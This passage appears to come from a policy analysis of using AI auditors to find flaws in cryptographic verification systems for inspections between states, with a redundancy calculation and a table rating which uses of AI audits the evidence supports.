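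Redundancy can reduce the damage from the flaws that remain. Cankaya's design uses three separate systems, one of which belongs to the inspected party. To cheat, that party must make the other two give the same false answer. Suppose it has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each. If the flaws are independent, its chance of compromising both is 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that it knows a usable flaw in something they share, such as a software library, the total rises to about 3%. AI auditors could help keep that total low by looking for code or assumptions that the systems have in common.

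These advantages support some uses much better than others:

| Use of an AI audit | Does the evidence support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws before deployment | Yes | AI auditors have found severe flaws in deployed proof systems, and both sides can rerun a demonstration |
| Searching again after each change or new model | Yes | The searches are cheap, and new code and new models have both led to findings |
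| Explaining a failed check | Probably, if the bug reproduces the failure | Repeating a failure is a clear test, but nobody has tried it in a dispute between states |
| Writing proofs about small components | Yes, with expert review | Both sides can check the proof, but people must check the specification and its link to the device |
| Treating a clean report as evidence that nobody can forge proofs | Only weakly | Recall is unknown, and the opponent may have better models or have planted the flaw |
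| Relying on a rival's clean report | No | The rival may hide what it found |
| Replacing physical inspection or research on the cryptography | No | A code audit covers neither |

The evidence is weakest for designs that rely on one zkVM or one manufacturer's attestation to establish whether a state has complied. A single unreported flaw could then defeat every check, and the inspecting party would be protected only if its own auditors had searched for flaws at least as well as the inspected state. A missed flaw is less likely to let a state cheat undetected if the design also keeps records for rechecking and uses independent systems.
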